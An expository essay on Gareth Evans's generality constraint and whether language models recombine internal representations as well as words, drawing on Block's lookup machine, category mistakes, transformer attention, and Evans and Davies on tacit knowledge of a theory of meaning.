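# Recombining Words and Recombining Representations in Language Models

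## The generality constraint and how a language model represents things

The generality constraint is a principle in the philosophy of mind that Gareth Evans set out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Roughly, it holds that thoughts are made of parts that can be recombined, so anyone who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall. Evans was writing about people, but philosophers have since used the principle to test whether other creatures have concepts. The test is hard to apply to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can write "Sally is short" as readily as "Sally is tall", and can do the same with nearly any name and any adjective. This shows that it can recombine words, but not whether anything inside the model recombines in the same way, a question that takes both philosophy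 and engineering to state properly.

### Evans's grid

In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau quote Evans's official wording. It requires anyone who has the thought that *a* is F to have the concepts needed to entertain the thought that *a* is G as well, where G can be any property "of which he has a conception". Here *a* stands for an individual, and F and G stand for properties. To entertain a thought is to have it in mind, without necessarily believing it.

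That wording changes the property and leaves the individual alone. A footnote on the same page supplies the other half. Evans there describes the thought that *a* is F as "lying at the intersection of two series of thoughts", one running through *a* is F, *b* is F, *c* is F, and the other through *a* is F, *a* is G, *a* is H. Drawn out, the two series make a grid:

| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
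| ***a*** | *a* is F | *a* is G | *a* is H |
| ***b*** | *b* is F | *b* is G | *b* is H |
| ***c*** | *c* is F | *c* is G | *c* is H |

Each thought is a cell in a table. Someone who can think at least one thought in row *a* and at least one in column G must also be able to think the thought where the two meet.

Clapp and Duhau point out a slip in Evans's original formulation. Evans writes as though the letters stood for things and their properties, but the labels on the rows and columns have to be the thinker's own concepts, its ways of thinking of Sally or of being tall. The size of the grid therefore depends on which concepts the thinker has. A mind that can think that Mary loves John may be unable to think that Peter loves Mary because it cannot think about Peter, and this does not violate the constraint.

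The grid also grows in a peculiar way. A thinker with a hundred concepts of individuals and a hundred of properties has ten thousand cells, and learning one more property adds a hundred thoughts at a stroke. Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, remarks that this would be a total mystery if each thought were a separate accomplishment. Evans's explanation is that thinking that *a* is F exercises two abilities, one for thinking of *a* and one for thinking of a thing as F, so that whoever has the ability for F can turn it on *b* and *c* as well. (The explanation does not need infinitely many thoughts. Philosophers call the capacity for those productivity, and it is a different topic.)

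Evans qualified the principle in two places. One qualification is a "proviso about the categorical appropriateness of the predicates to the subjects", which exempts thoughts that apply a property to the wrong kind of individual. For example, a person who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime, although some later philosophers would apply the principle to that thought too.

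Evans's other hedge weakens the constraint more. Just after stating the constraint, he allows that it may be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". Clapp and Duhau find it unclear why he added this. Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, offers one kind of reason. A blow to the head, or a thought too traumatic to form, could leave someone unable to think a particular thought despite having all the concepts it requires. Clapp and Duhau suggest a more permissive reading, on which a thinker can be credited with a thought while being able to think only some of its neighbors. That reading requires saying how many, and Evans gave no number. So the inability to think one thought, or a handful, isn't enough to show that a thinker fails the constraint.

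### Representing without a grid

Evans's generality constraint is useful because it separates thought from other ways of representing the world. Many states carry information and guide behavior without meeting it. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes them as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought, and treats the constraint as an influential condition on being a concept.

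Evans gives an example from hearing. To locate a sound, the brain makes a calculation that depends on the speed of sound and the distance between the ears. Evans says we can credit the brain with representing both quantities without supposing that it could represent the speed of light or the distance between anything else. Because this example concerns a computation in the brain rather than anyone's experience, Grzankowski adds one from vision. In a long array of color patches, two neighbors, X and Y, look the same. A third patch, Z, is too far away for the viewer to get a good look at it and X together. The viewer can see each patch and can see that X matches Y, but has to rely on memory to compare X with Z. Since that might be due to the limits of the viewer's eyesight, Grzankowski takes a cleaner case from Davies, in which a creature has a detector for hawks diving on beetles but none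 for beetles diving on hawks.

Philosophers describe the contrast as one between conceptual and nonconceptual content, where content is the way a state represents things as being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), a state has nonconceptual content when it can represent the world although its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify what it represents. Belief is the standard example of a state with conceptual content, since nobody can believe that the car is in the driveway without a concept of a car. Whether perception has conceptual content is disputed. Evans doubted that people have as many color concepts as there are shades they can tell apart, and a person may well see that two red chips differ while having only the concept *red* for both. John McDowell replied that the viewer can always think of *that shade*. Heck considers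 Evans's argument weaker than its users suppose, because it shows that people can perceive things without having the concepts for them, but leaves open whether seeing and believing have different kinds of content. Heck thinks the difference that matters is structural. The mental map that someone uses to get around Boston does not divide into parts in any determinate way, and no map is the negation of another. Evans counted perceptual information as nonconceptual. In a passage that Bermúdez and Macpherson quote in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, he held that this information becomes experience only when it feeds "a thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system".

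A neural network, too, could represent many things and use those representations without being able to recombine them freely, as the brain does when it locates a sound.

### Systematicity and compositionality

Discussions of the constraint usually bring in systematicity, a term that the American philosopher Jerry Fodor made standard. Abilities are systematic when they are linked. In the stock example, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, if you can think that John loves Mary, you can also think that Mary loves John. Systematicity resembles Evans's constraint, and Clapp and Duhau treat it as some version of it, but Fodor and Evans were making different kinds of claim. Fodor took systematicity to be an observed fact about human minds, which he explained by proposing that people think in mental sentences that reuse the same mental words. Evans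 set out in advance a condition that anything must meet to count as thought. A creature that could think only one of the pair would be a counterexample to a generalization like Fodor's, while Evans would doubt whether it was thinking at all.

Compositionality is the claim that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the whole expression means. This is the formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes as its reference point. The meaning of "the kitten sleeps", for example, depends on "the", "kitten", "sleeps" and how they fit together. The claim is about meanings, whereas Evans's constraint is about what a thinker can do. Compositionality would help explain why someone who understands "the kitten sleeps", and knows how puppies relate to kittens, also understands "the puppy sleeps". But the link between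 those abilities does not entail compositionality, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes in its entry on the subject. Nor does compositionality guarantee that a part makes the same contribution in every expression. Its contribution could vary with context, and the varying contributions could still determine the meaning of the whole. This could happen in a language model, since the numbers the model computes for a word change with the words around it.

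### One sentence through a model

A language model is an artificial neural network: in effect a very large formula, whose behavior depends on a huge stock of adjustable numbers, its weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its basic task is next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, it computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that this one comes next:

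$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

During training, an algorithm compares these predictions with the actual next token in a very large body of text and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The dominant design is the transformer, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes for philosophers.

Suppose a language model is given the unfinished sentence "Sally is tall and Mary is", where each word is one token. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers learned during training. These embeddings don't yet depend on context, so apart from a marker of position in some designs, both occurrences of "is" get the same list, and "Mary" gets the list it would get in any other sentence.

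The six lists then go up through a stack of layers, and each layer rewrites all of them. Most of the interest is in the operation called attention, which moves information between positions. Simplified, it replaces the list $x_i$ at position $i$ with

$$x_i + \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, V x_j$$

The shares $w_{ij}$ add up to one and determine how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The model computes them anew for each input. $V$ is a table of learned weights that selects what position $j$ passes on. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the list at "it" needs a large share from "class". Every layer runs several such operations, called attention heads, in parallel, and a head can specialize, for instance in linking verbs to their subjects. After attention, the layer transforms each position's list separately.

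The lists at the two occurrences of "is" now begin to differ. The last one may have taken in something from "Mary", its subject, and something from "tall" and "and", which together suggest that a comparison is coming. We would need experiments to find out what a given model's heads do here. But the sum in the formula runs only over positions up to $i$, so the list at "Sally" never receives anything from "tall". The model can therefore combine Sally and tallness only at the word "tall" or later.

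These lists are called the model's activations. Each one holds the numbers the model computes at a given layer and word position while processing an input. The model computes its probabilities from the activation at the last position in the top layer. It might give "short" a high probability and "tall" and "not" lower ones. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. To write a whole reply, the program repeatedly picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs another forward pass on the longer text.

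The objective used to train a system does not fully describe what goes on in it, so a model trained to predict tokens may do more than predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call the failure to see this the redescription fallacy. The opposite mistake is to call every activation a representation. Millière and Buckner require that the activation reliably carry information about something and that the model's later processing use that information. If a pattern of activation differs according to whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, that shows only that the pattern carries information. If erasing the difference makes the model follow "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are", then the model was using it. They add that a representation must be able to be wrong, which requires some account of what the state is for.

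### Words, activations and contents

Suppose the model finishes the sentence with "short". With a less common name and adjective, the resulting combination of familiar words might not appear anywhere in the training text. Text-level recombination is the ability to produce or accept new grammatical combinations of familiar words. Language models plainly have this ability, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models' output includes text that isn't in their training data.

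Representational recombination would mean that the model uses the same internal state for Mary in "Mary is tall" and "Mary is short", with the same effects, and the same state for *short* whether the short one is Mary or Sally. A list-like system, with a separate entry for each whole sentence and no shared parts, could produce the same words. The *Open Encyclopedia* entry on compositionality makes a similar distinction between outcome compositionality, where inputs and outputs merely look compositional, and process compositionality, where the system carries out the corresponding computations. It concludes that large language models seem to achieve process compositionality at least in some instances. However, it is not obvious what counts as "the same state", because "Mary" has one embedding everywhere, but a few layers up its activation depends on the words that came before.

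Evans's constraint is about contents, such as *that Mary is short*. Contents can recombine on the page without recombining in the machine, because a reader of English will take "Mary is short" to mean that Mary is short whatever process printed it. (Some philosophers hold that a model's words have meaning apart from such readers because they inherit their reference from the human text in the training data, and others deny this.) Activations could also recombine without the right contents. A reusable state might encode only that a singular noun has appeared, in which case it would be the same for Mary and Sally.

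When a language model produces or accepts a new combination of words saying that *a* is F, do its activations also combine a reusable state for *a* with another for F? If so, do those states represent *a* and being F?

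## Why producing any grammatical combination of words is not enough

It would be convenient if a model's output could answer these questions for us. Someone might argue as follows:

1. A language model can produce the sentence "*a* is G" for every name *a* and every predicate G that it has met.
2. Whatever can produce the sentence "*a* is G" can entertain the thought that *a* is G.
3. So a language model can entertain every thought in Evans's grid, and it meets the generality constraint.

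The claim about what models can produce is close enough to true to accept. The problem is in step 2, which links sentences to thoughts.

We rely on that link all the time with people. The philosopher Cheryl Chen explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that we assume someone who says "It's raining" knows about weather and has felt rain on the skin. (She doubts that ChatGPT is embedded in the world in the way that genuine understanding requires.) Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar assumption in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a well-known attack on neural networks as models of the mind. They assume, as they think most psychologists do, that understanding a sentence involves entertaining the thought it expresses. But that premise is about understanding, and the argument from output needs one about producing. Fodor and Pylyshyn often write "produce/understand"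 as though it were one ability. That does no harm with native speakers, who can do both, but we can't assume that a machine that can produce a sentence also understands it.

### Three ways to fill the grid

A very short program can produce every sentence in the grid. Its grammar might be:

```
Sentence  →  Name "is" Adjective
Name      →  Sally | Mary | Caesar | ...
Adjective →  tall | short | prime | ...
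```

A program stores a hundred names and a hundred adjectives, picks one of each at random, and prints "is" between them. If it runs for long enough, it will produce all ten thousand possible sentences. It reuses its parts, since a single stored entry for "Sally" serves in a hundred different sentences. But the program represents nothing. The entry "Sally" carries no information about anyone, and if we replaced it with "blick", the program would run exactly as before. So a system can have reusable parts that combine freely and still have no thoughts, if the parts aren't about anything.

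Unlike a random generator, a language model assigns probabilities that depend on the preceding words. After "Sally is six foot two, so her friends call her", the generator would still give "tall" and "short" one chance in a hundred each.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described an imaginary machine that does take account of what came before. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies in a typed conversation, which is what the Turing test examines. In his thought experiment, a large team of programmers lists every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's contributions make sense. The list is enormous but finite. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator then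 types C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for exactly that point in the conversation.

This machine could also fill the grid. If someone asks it whether Sally is short and then whether Mary is, it will return a sensible recorded reply each time. But the replies don't share a state for *short*, and the programmers could erase one reply without affecting the other. The machine is a list-like system, even though the people who wrote the list had thoughts with recombinable parts.

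An obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposes "utterly arbitrarily" that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences to the hour. That gives

$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the target is a claim about what intelligence is. The reply works equally well against step 2 if step 2 is a claim about what it is to entertain a thought. It works less well if step 2 is only a rule of thumb, to the effect that fluent systems usually have the thoughts their sentences express. An impossible machine is poor evidence against a rule of thumb.

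Real language models aren't lookup machines either. Millière and Buckner note that models memorize some training passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited. Models also learn, and Block expected that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even if people built it. But a machine that doesn't store a complete list of conversations need not work by recombination. Block sketches a hybrid that stores a fairly small number of conversations and fills the gaps with a "bag of tricks" like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot.

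Some philosophers deny that a machine's internal workings determine whether it is intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the nature of its linguistic behavior matters instead. Rapaport (2026) defends Turing on different grounds, arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. Neither view helps the argument from output much, because whether a system uses the same internal state for Mary in many sentences is a question about its internal workings, whatever we decide about intelligence.

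Fodor and Pylyshyn's example involves a person who certainly does have thoughts. Imagine learning English by memorizing an enormous phrase book. You might learn that "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" is the way to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, or that it's raining. Fodor and Pylyshyn offer this as a picture of what native speakers are *not* like. Nobody who grew up speaking English can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. (They allow that we do learn vocabulary this way, since someone can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".)

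A phrase-book learner can be detected by the sentences it is unable to produce. If the book contains all ten thousand sentences of the grid, the learner can produce every one, but it still has ten thousand separate skills and could forget any one of them while keeping the rest. Unlike the random generator, this learner uses each sentence to say what the sentence means, but its skills have no parts in common.

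When training adjusts a language model's weights to better predict one sentence, it also changes how the model handles many others, because the sentences go through largely the same weights. A model is therefore unlikely to be simply a phrase book. But sharing weights does not show how finely the model divides its sentences into parts, since one set of weights can carry out many routines that have little to do with one another.

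### What counts as entertaining a thought

Evans's wording leaves some room to insist that all these systems satisfy his constraint. Clapp and Duhau argue that the constraint is a template, which anyone applying it must complete by deciding what kind of ability the thinker needs, what it takes to entertain a thought, and which substitutions the thinker has to manage, such as putting *b* for *a* or G for F.

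Having an ability means, roughly, that you would do the thing if conditions were right, and people can disagree about how far those conditions may be from the actual ones. A chatbot whose developers have trained it not to insult people may never write "Sally is stupid". Block separates dispositions, which depend on which outputs follow which inputs, from capacities, which may also need the right internal state, such as a motive. The chatbot may well have the capacity without the disposition. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp proposes a more demanding reading of "ability", on which a creature that is able to think something can think it independently of any particular stimulus. A language model computes nothing until somebody gives it text, though it would produce most ordinary sentences in response to many different texts.

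The choice of what it takes to entertain a thought matters most here. On the weakest reading, you entertain "Mary is short" if you can recognize it as a grammatical sentence. You might also have to recognize that it could be true or false, or to grasp its truth conditions, which means knowing what the world would have to be like for it to be true. A still stronger reading would require that you be able to check. Clapp and Duhau report that Evans himself required knowing what it would be for the thought to be true. A system that prints "Mary is short" has clearly met only the weakest of these conditions, if that. (The random generator doesn't recognize anything, although it never makes a grammatical mistake.)

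Versions of the constraint also differ in how many substitutions they require. *The Varieties of Reference* officially requires all suitable ones. *The Generality of Particular Thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for a strong version and offers a new argument for a weaker one.

If we read every part of the constraint strictly, people fail to satisfy it. Clapp and Duhau give the example "Obama passed the health care bill", which most of us understand well enough. Swapping the two noun phrases gives "The health care bill passed Obama". We can see that this is grammatical, but without context we have no idea what would make it true. If we read every part loosely, the constraint is so easy to satisfy that we learn nothing when something satisfies it.

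Clapp and Duhau show how this happens in Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of systematicity. When Fodor and Pylyshyn explain what makes a speaker's abilities systematic, they require only that someone who takes "John loves the girl" to be a sentence must also take "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" to be sentences. Write $R(S)$ for "the subject can recognize $S$ as grammatical", and $\mathrm{Perm}(S)$ for the other grammatical sentences that use only the words of $S$. The requirement is then that, for every sentence $S$,

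$$R(S) \;\Rightarrow\; R(P) \ \text{ for every } P \in \mathrm{Perm}(S)$$

For English this is a real test, because English grammar doesn't depend on any one speaker, so someone halfway through an English course could fail it. Language models do very well on tests of this general kind. Researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a sentence that differ in a single grammatical feature. Millière and Buckner cite a large body of such work, which suggests that modern models' predictions are sensitive to abstract grammatical structure, even when the related words are far apart.

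The requirement becomes trivial when we apply it to the language of thought, the inner code in which Fodor believed people think. What counts as a sentence in this code depends on what the thinker can do with it, not on an independent grammar, so the thinker can recognize all its sentences. Clapp and Duhau imagine a creature with a "phrase-bookish" inner code, a list of sentences that have no parts. None of these sentences can be rearranged, so $\mathrm{Perm}(S)$ is always empty and the creature automatically meets the requirement, even though the constraint should exclude it.

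The same problem could arise with a language model. If we count whatever combinations of activations the model produces as "grammatical", it will satisfy a generality constraint on its activations no matter how it works. For a real test, we have to specify beforehand what the parts are and which combinations of them the model should be able to form.

### The bee's two maps

The phrase-bookish creature shows why Clapp and Duhau insist on naming a representational system, meaning a set of basic representations and a grammar for combining them. They develop the point with an example from Peter Carruthers. A bee may be able to think that there is nectar 200 meters north of the hive. It may also be able to think that the brood chamber is above it. But it might be unable to think that there is nectar 200 meters north of the brood chamber. The bee finds its way by the sun outside the hive and by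 gravity and smell in the dark inside, and it may have no way to combine the two kinds of information.

Carruthers concludes from this that a strict generality constraint would probably deny concepts to bees, and prefers a weaker constraint. Clapp and Duhau object that if the bee has two representational systems, each with its own grammar, then a thought about nectar north of the brood chamber isn't well formed in either. The bee may still be able to think every thought that each system allows, and so meet even the strict constraint within each.

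This defense of the bee needs a constraint, because almost any failure to recombine could be explained by a boundary between systems. We could even assign every sentence in the phrase book to its own system. For the bee, there is at least independent evidence of a boundary, because the bee uses different senses to navigate with each system.

Clapp and Duhau raise a related objection to Heck's claim that beliefs satisfy the constraint while visual perceptions don't. They compare two notations for the four squares of a two-by-two grid. In one, ⟨1,2⟩ and ⟨2,1⟩ name different squares because the order of the numbers matters. In the other, one coordinate is a letter and the other a number, so (a,1) and (1,a) name the same square. It makes no sense to ask whether the second notation lets you switch the order of the coordinates, because it has no order to switch. Nor does it make sense to ask whether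 vision lets you exchange subjects and predicates unless vision has subjects and predicates.

Unlike the bee, a language model can easily express "There is nectar 200 meters north of the brood chamber," because English has words for distances and for parts of a hive, and a grammar that joins them. This shows only that English is a single system for describing both. Inside the model, the states it uses for compass directions and those it uses for the layout of a hive might combine, or they might be as separate as the bee's. We also can't assume that a model's activations have anything corresponding to subject and predicate just because its sentences do.

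### "Caesar is a prime number"

Evans's exemption for properties that don't suit the individual raises another question about which substitutions count. If a thinker need not be able to think that Caesar is prime, what should we conclude when a language model handles the sentence "Caesar is prime" perfectly well?

Sentences like "The number two is blue" are category mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* describes them as having a distinctive oddness that is easier to recognize than to define. It differs from the oddness of a false sentence like "2 + 2 = 5" or an ungrammatical string like "The ran this". In 1965 Noam Chomsky proposed that category mistakes break rules of grammar, which would make "Caesar is a prime number" ungrammatical. One difficulty is that "John dreamt that the number two is green" seems a good sentence, whereas putting an ungrammatical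 string after "John dreamt that" produces another ungrammatical string. Most linguists seem to hold that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. Others have thought them false, and Quine dismissed the charge of meaninglessness as "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

In 2004 Camp argued against Evans's exemption, starting from the fact that many category mistakes support inferences. If Caesar is a prime number, then Caesar has no divisors except himself and one, and some prime number crossed the Rubicon. People use such inferences to make sense of metaphors, as when Macbeth calls life a walking shadow. Camp sees no good reason to deny that a sentence with this kind of role has truth conditions. On this view a competent thinker can think that Caesar is prime, and ought to be able to, so no combination should be exempt.

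Ion (2018), in *Structured Propositions, Unity, and the Sense-Nonsense Distinction*, defends the opposite view. Ion compares "My jacket is completely blue and completely green" with "Caesar is baking the number 2". The jacket sentence represents an impossible situation, but the baking sentence represents no situation at all, because no relation between a person and a number could be baking. It therefore expresses no proposition. We may think we understand it because we supply something extra, as when we make sense of a pregnant toothbrush by picturing a cartoon. Ion also allows that a category mistake like this can play the same part in someone's thinking as a sentence with content, even though it has none.

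If you ask a chatbot whether Caesar is a prime number, it will usually explain that Caesar was a person and that only whole numbers can be prime. If you ask it to suppose that he was a prime number, it can also draw the kind of conclusions Camp describes. If Evans was right to exempt such cases, these answers don't bear on whether the model meets the constraint, which never required the thought that Caesar is prime. If Ion is right, there is no such thought, and a system can handle the sentence fluently without one. Only on Camp's view could the model's success fill another cell in the grid, and we would still want to know whether it used the same states that it uses for Caesar in sentences about Gaul and for primes in sentences about arithmetic.

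It may not have needed to, because Rudolf Carnap used this sentence as an example of nonsense in 1932 and philosophers have discussed it ever since. A model may have seen both the sentence and the standard comments on it many times in training. "The Treaty of Utrecht is left-handed" would be a better test, but not a decisive one, because a model could explain what is wrong with it from the general rule that only people and animals are left-handed, without needing much that is specific to that treaty.

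### Apt replies and correct inferences

A defender of the argument from output can fairly object that grammar was never what made the output impressive. Models answer questions, detect contradictions and draw correct conclusions from sentences that nobody has written before. Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could "give an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence". Language models now come close enough to doing this that comparing them with a random generator seems perverse.

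This reply adds something, because sensible inferences require much more than recognizing grammatical sentences and come closer to what Evans meant by knowing what it would be for a thought to be true. On some theories, they are also evidence of meaning. Conceptual role semantics holds that a concept gets its meaning from its inferential connections with other concepts, and Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Piantadosi and Hill that language models learn such connections from text. Critics question whether statistical associations between words are the right kind of connection. A model's limited capacity to memorize also makes it very likely that it shares some parts across combinations. A system could handle ten thousand combinations correctly with two hundred reusable parts, which would take much less capacity than ten thousand separate solutions.

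Suppose a model reads "Sally is a vet. Mary is a pilot." and answers "Mary" when asked who flies planes. It might have formed a state that represents Mary as a pilot and that it could use for any question about her. Or it might have a rule for questions about flying, which finds the word "pilot" and copies the name before it. The copying rule works for every name, including newly invented ones, so it passes a test that varies only the names. But it doesn't require the model to represent Mary as anything more than a word to copy. The model may need another rule to answer who needs a license to do their job in the air. With enough such rules, its answers to any ordinary set of questions would match those of a model that uses one state for Mary throughout.

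Some observers think that models do work somewhat like this. Mims, in *We Now Know How AI “Thinks”*, argues that they simulate intelligence by learning "an enormous number of rules of thumb" and applying them selectively. A model could also interpolate, handling a new case by its similarity to cases it has met. It might deal correctly with "Sally is tall" because the sentence resembles many others about Susan and Sarah. According to Millière and Buckner, skeptics who favor this explanation can point out that models sometimes fail after superficial changes to a problem's wording or structure. A single model could also use reusable states for common names and properties, local rules for others, and memorized sentences for a few.

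Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner stress that performance can mislead in both directions. A model can give right answers for the wrong reasons, perhaps because the test questions were in its training data or because a superficial pattern happened to match the correct answers. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Controlled tests can rule out some of these explanations and make it harder for a model to pass without having the ability.

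We can credit people with thoughts without examining their brains because we already know a good deal about them. They learn from far less text than a language model does, and nobody has stored a list of replies in their brains. When a child says that Mary is short, we can assume she means it, rather than that she is only following local rules or repeating memorized sentences. Those are serious alternative explanations for a language model's output, so we need more evidence than fluency, which does little to show which explanation is right.

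### Arguing from the training objective

Skeptics can use Evans's constraint against language models too. They can argue that a model learns only to predict the next token, so it produces words without having thoughts. On this view, however many sentences the model can write, it never has the thought that *a* is F, so it can't move from that thought to the thought that *a* is G.

This argument is also made without looking inside the model, and it commits the redescription fallacy. Millière and Buckner point out that it overlooks the training that follows next-token prediction. Developers turn a model into a chatbot by training it further on examples of good replies and then on people's rankings of its answers, so predicting text is not the only thing that shaped it. Even if it were, it wouldn't follow that predicting text is all the model does. Natural selection favored brains that helped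 their owners reproduce, but that doesn't mean reproducing is all brains do. Similarly, Millière and Buckner note that a model may learn translation or mathematics even though its training rewarded only text prediction.

Training rewards a model for better predictions, however it makes them. A reusable state for Mary would help a model predict sentences about her, and so would a large enough collection of local rules. We therefore can't tell from the training objective which of them a given model has. Mims's claim about rules of thumb is about what happens inside the model, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

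The training objective does bear on what a model's states are *about*. Some theories tie a state's content to the job that training selected it for, and next-token prediction rewards getting words right. These theories can easily explain how a model comes to represent whether a noun is singular. They have more difficulty explaining how a model could represent Mary herself, or her height, although Millière and Buckner mention a proposal that training on human preferences can select for states with the job of carrying information about the world. That difficulty gives skeptics a serious case for doubting that the states represent Mary and shortness, but it leaves open whether the model reuses the same states from one sentence to the next.

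## What it means for the representations themselves to recombine

In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), published a year before *The Varieties of Reference*, Evans proposed what it would be for a speaker to reuse the same state from one sentence to the next. The paper is about how people understand language, and its main example is a language small enough to write out in full.

### A language of a hundred sentences

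The language has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, F to O. Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are a hundred sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry. The predicate F means bald and G means happy, so F*a* means that John is bald.

A theory of meaning for this language is a set of axioms from which we can work out what each sentence means. The simplest is a list:

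```
"Fa" is true if John is bald, and false otherwise.
"Ga" is true if John is happy, and false otherwise.
"Fb" is true if Harry is bald, and false otherwise.
...
```

The list has a hundred axioms. Another theory has an axiom for each word, and one for joining words together:

```
"a" stands for John.                                  (ten like this)
"F" applies to a thing if and only if it is bald.     (ten like this)
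A sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to
what its name stands for.                             (one)
```

The axiom for *a*, the axiom for F and the joining rule together imply that F*a* is true if and only if John is bald. This theory has twenty-one axioms, or twenty if we write the joining rule into each predicate's axiom. It agrees with the list about all hundred sentences, so fluent speakers' answers about what each sentence means will fit both theories.

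Evans thought that one theory could still be true of a speaker and the other false. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on the debate that followed, he took the claim that someone tacitly knows a theory as "ascribing to that person a set of dispositions", one for each expression that has its own axiom. Evans needed these dispositions to be real states with causal effects, because dispositions in the everyday sense don't distinguish the two theories. Someone who had memorized all hundred sentences would also be disposed to take every sentence containing *a* to be about John. As Wright (1986) describes the proposal, the right theory depends on the causal structure of the underlying physical states, presumably brain states. A speaker embodies the word-by-word theory only if a single state, a common cause, helps to explain how they understand all ten sentences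 containing *a*, and likewise for every other word. If each of the ten sentences has a separate explanation, the speaker embodies the list.

Martin Davies made this more exact in 1987 by requiring the causes shared by a speaker's responses to match the steps shared by the theory's derivations. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, summarizes the account as requiring a separate element inside the person for each axiom, and a causal pattern among these elements that matches the logical pattern of the theory. The derivations of F*a* and G*a* both use the axiom for *a*, so the speaker's understanding of the two sentences must have a common cause. The derivations of F*a* and G*b* share only the joining rule. In the list theory, each axiom is used to derive only one sentence, while in the other theory the axiom for a word is used for ten sentences and the joining rule for all hundred.

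### Learning, losing and changing a name

We can look for these patterns without examining anyone's brain. Evans suggested watching how speakers acquire and lose their understanding, and Davies suggested also watching how they revise it.

Suppose a speaker who knows the whole language meets an eleventh name, *k*, in the sentence F*k*, and someone explains that this means that Kate is bald. The language now has 110 sentences. A speaker with a separate axiom for each sentence gains only the axiom for F*k*, and has to learn the other nine sentences about Kate separately. A speaker with an axiom for each word gains the axiom that *k* stands for Kate, and can then understand all ten.

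Now suppose a speaker has a stroke. If it destroys the state for *a* in someone who has an axiom for each word, that person loses ten sentences together and keeps the other ninety. A speaker with a list loses sentences one by one. If ten of the hundred disappeared at random, the chance that they would be the ten containing some one name is

$$\frac{10}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx \frac{1}{1.7 \times 10^{12}}$$

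so a loss that follows the boundaries of a name would be strong evidence against ten unconnected causes.

The two speakers also differ in how they correct a mistake. Suppose both have taken *a* to stand for John, and we tell them that F*a* really means that Jim is bald. The speaker who has an axiom for each word now takes all ten sentences containing *a* to be about Jim. The speaker who has a list corrects only that sentence and still takes G*a* to mean that John is happy.

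| What happens | A list of sentences | An axiom for each word |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker learns a new name from one sentence | 1 new sentence understood | 10 new sentences understood |
| The speaker loses one axiom used for *a* | 1 sentence lost | 10 sentences lost |
| The speaker corrects one sentence containing *a* | 1 sentence changes | 10 sentences change |

The way speakers revise their understanding can even distinguish the theory with twenty axioms from the one with twenty-one. Davies asked in the title of his paper whether this 5 percent difference could matter. Suppose that joining a predicate to a name turns out to say how something was yesterday. A speaker with a separate joining rule can change that rule once and understand all hundred sentences correctly, while a speaker who has the rule written into each predicate must change all ten predicates. Real speakers might also do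 something that none of these theories predicts, such as understanding six of the ten new sentences about Kate.

Davies wanted evidence from revision because patterns of forgetting can mislead. He imagined a speaker who has the hundred-axiom list but stores it in a ten-by-ten block of memory cells, which need two kinds of nutrient to survive, one flowing along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to John's row fails, the speaker forgets exactly the ten sentences about John, just as if they had lost an axiom for *a*. Davies argued that the nutrients would have had the same effect whatever information the cells contained. When we correct one cell in John's row, the other nine stay as they were, which shows that the speaker has a list.

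*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why there couldn't be a similar trick for revision, and one is easy to think of. If a speaker with a list starts to mishear *a* as *b*, all ten sentences about John will seem to be about Harry, though the list hasn't changed. But a fault like this can only turn one existing name into another, so it couldn't make the ten sentences be about Jim, who had no name in the language. A change that gives a word a new meaning is therefore better evidence than one that swaps it for a word the speaker already has.

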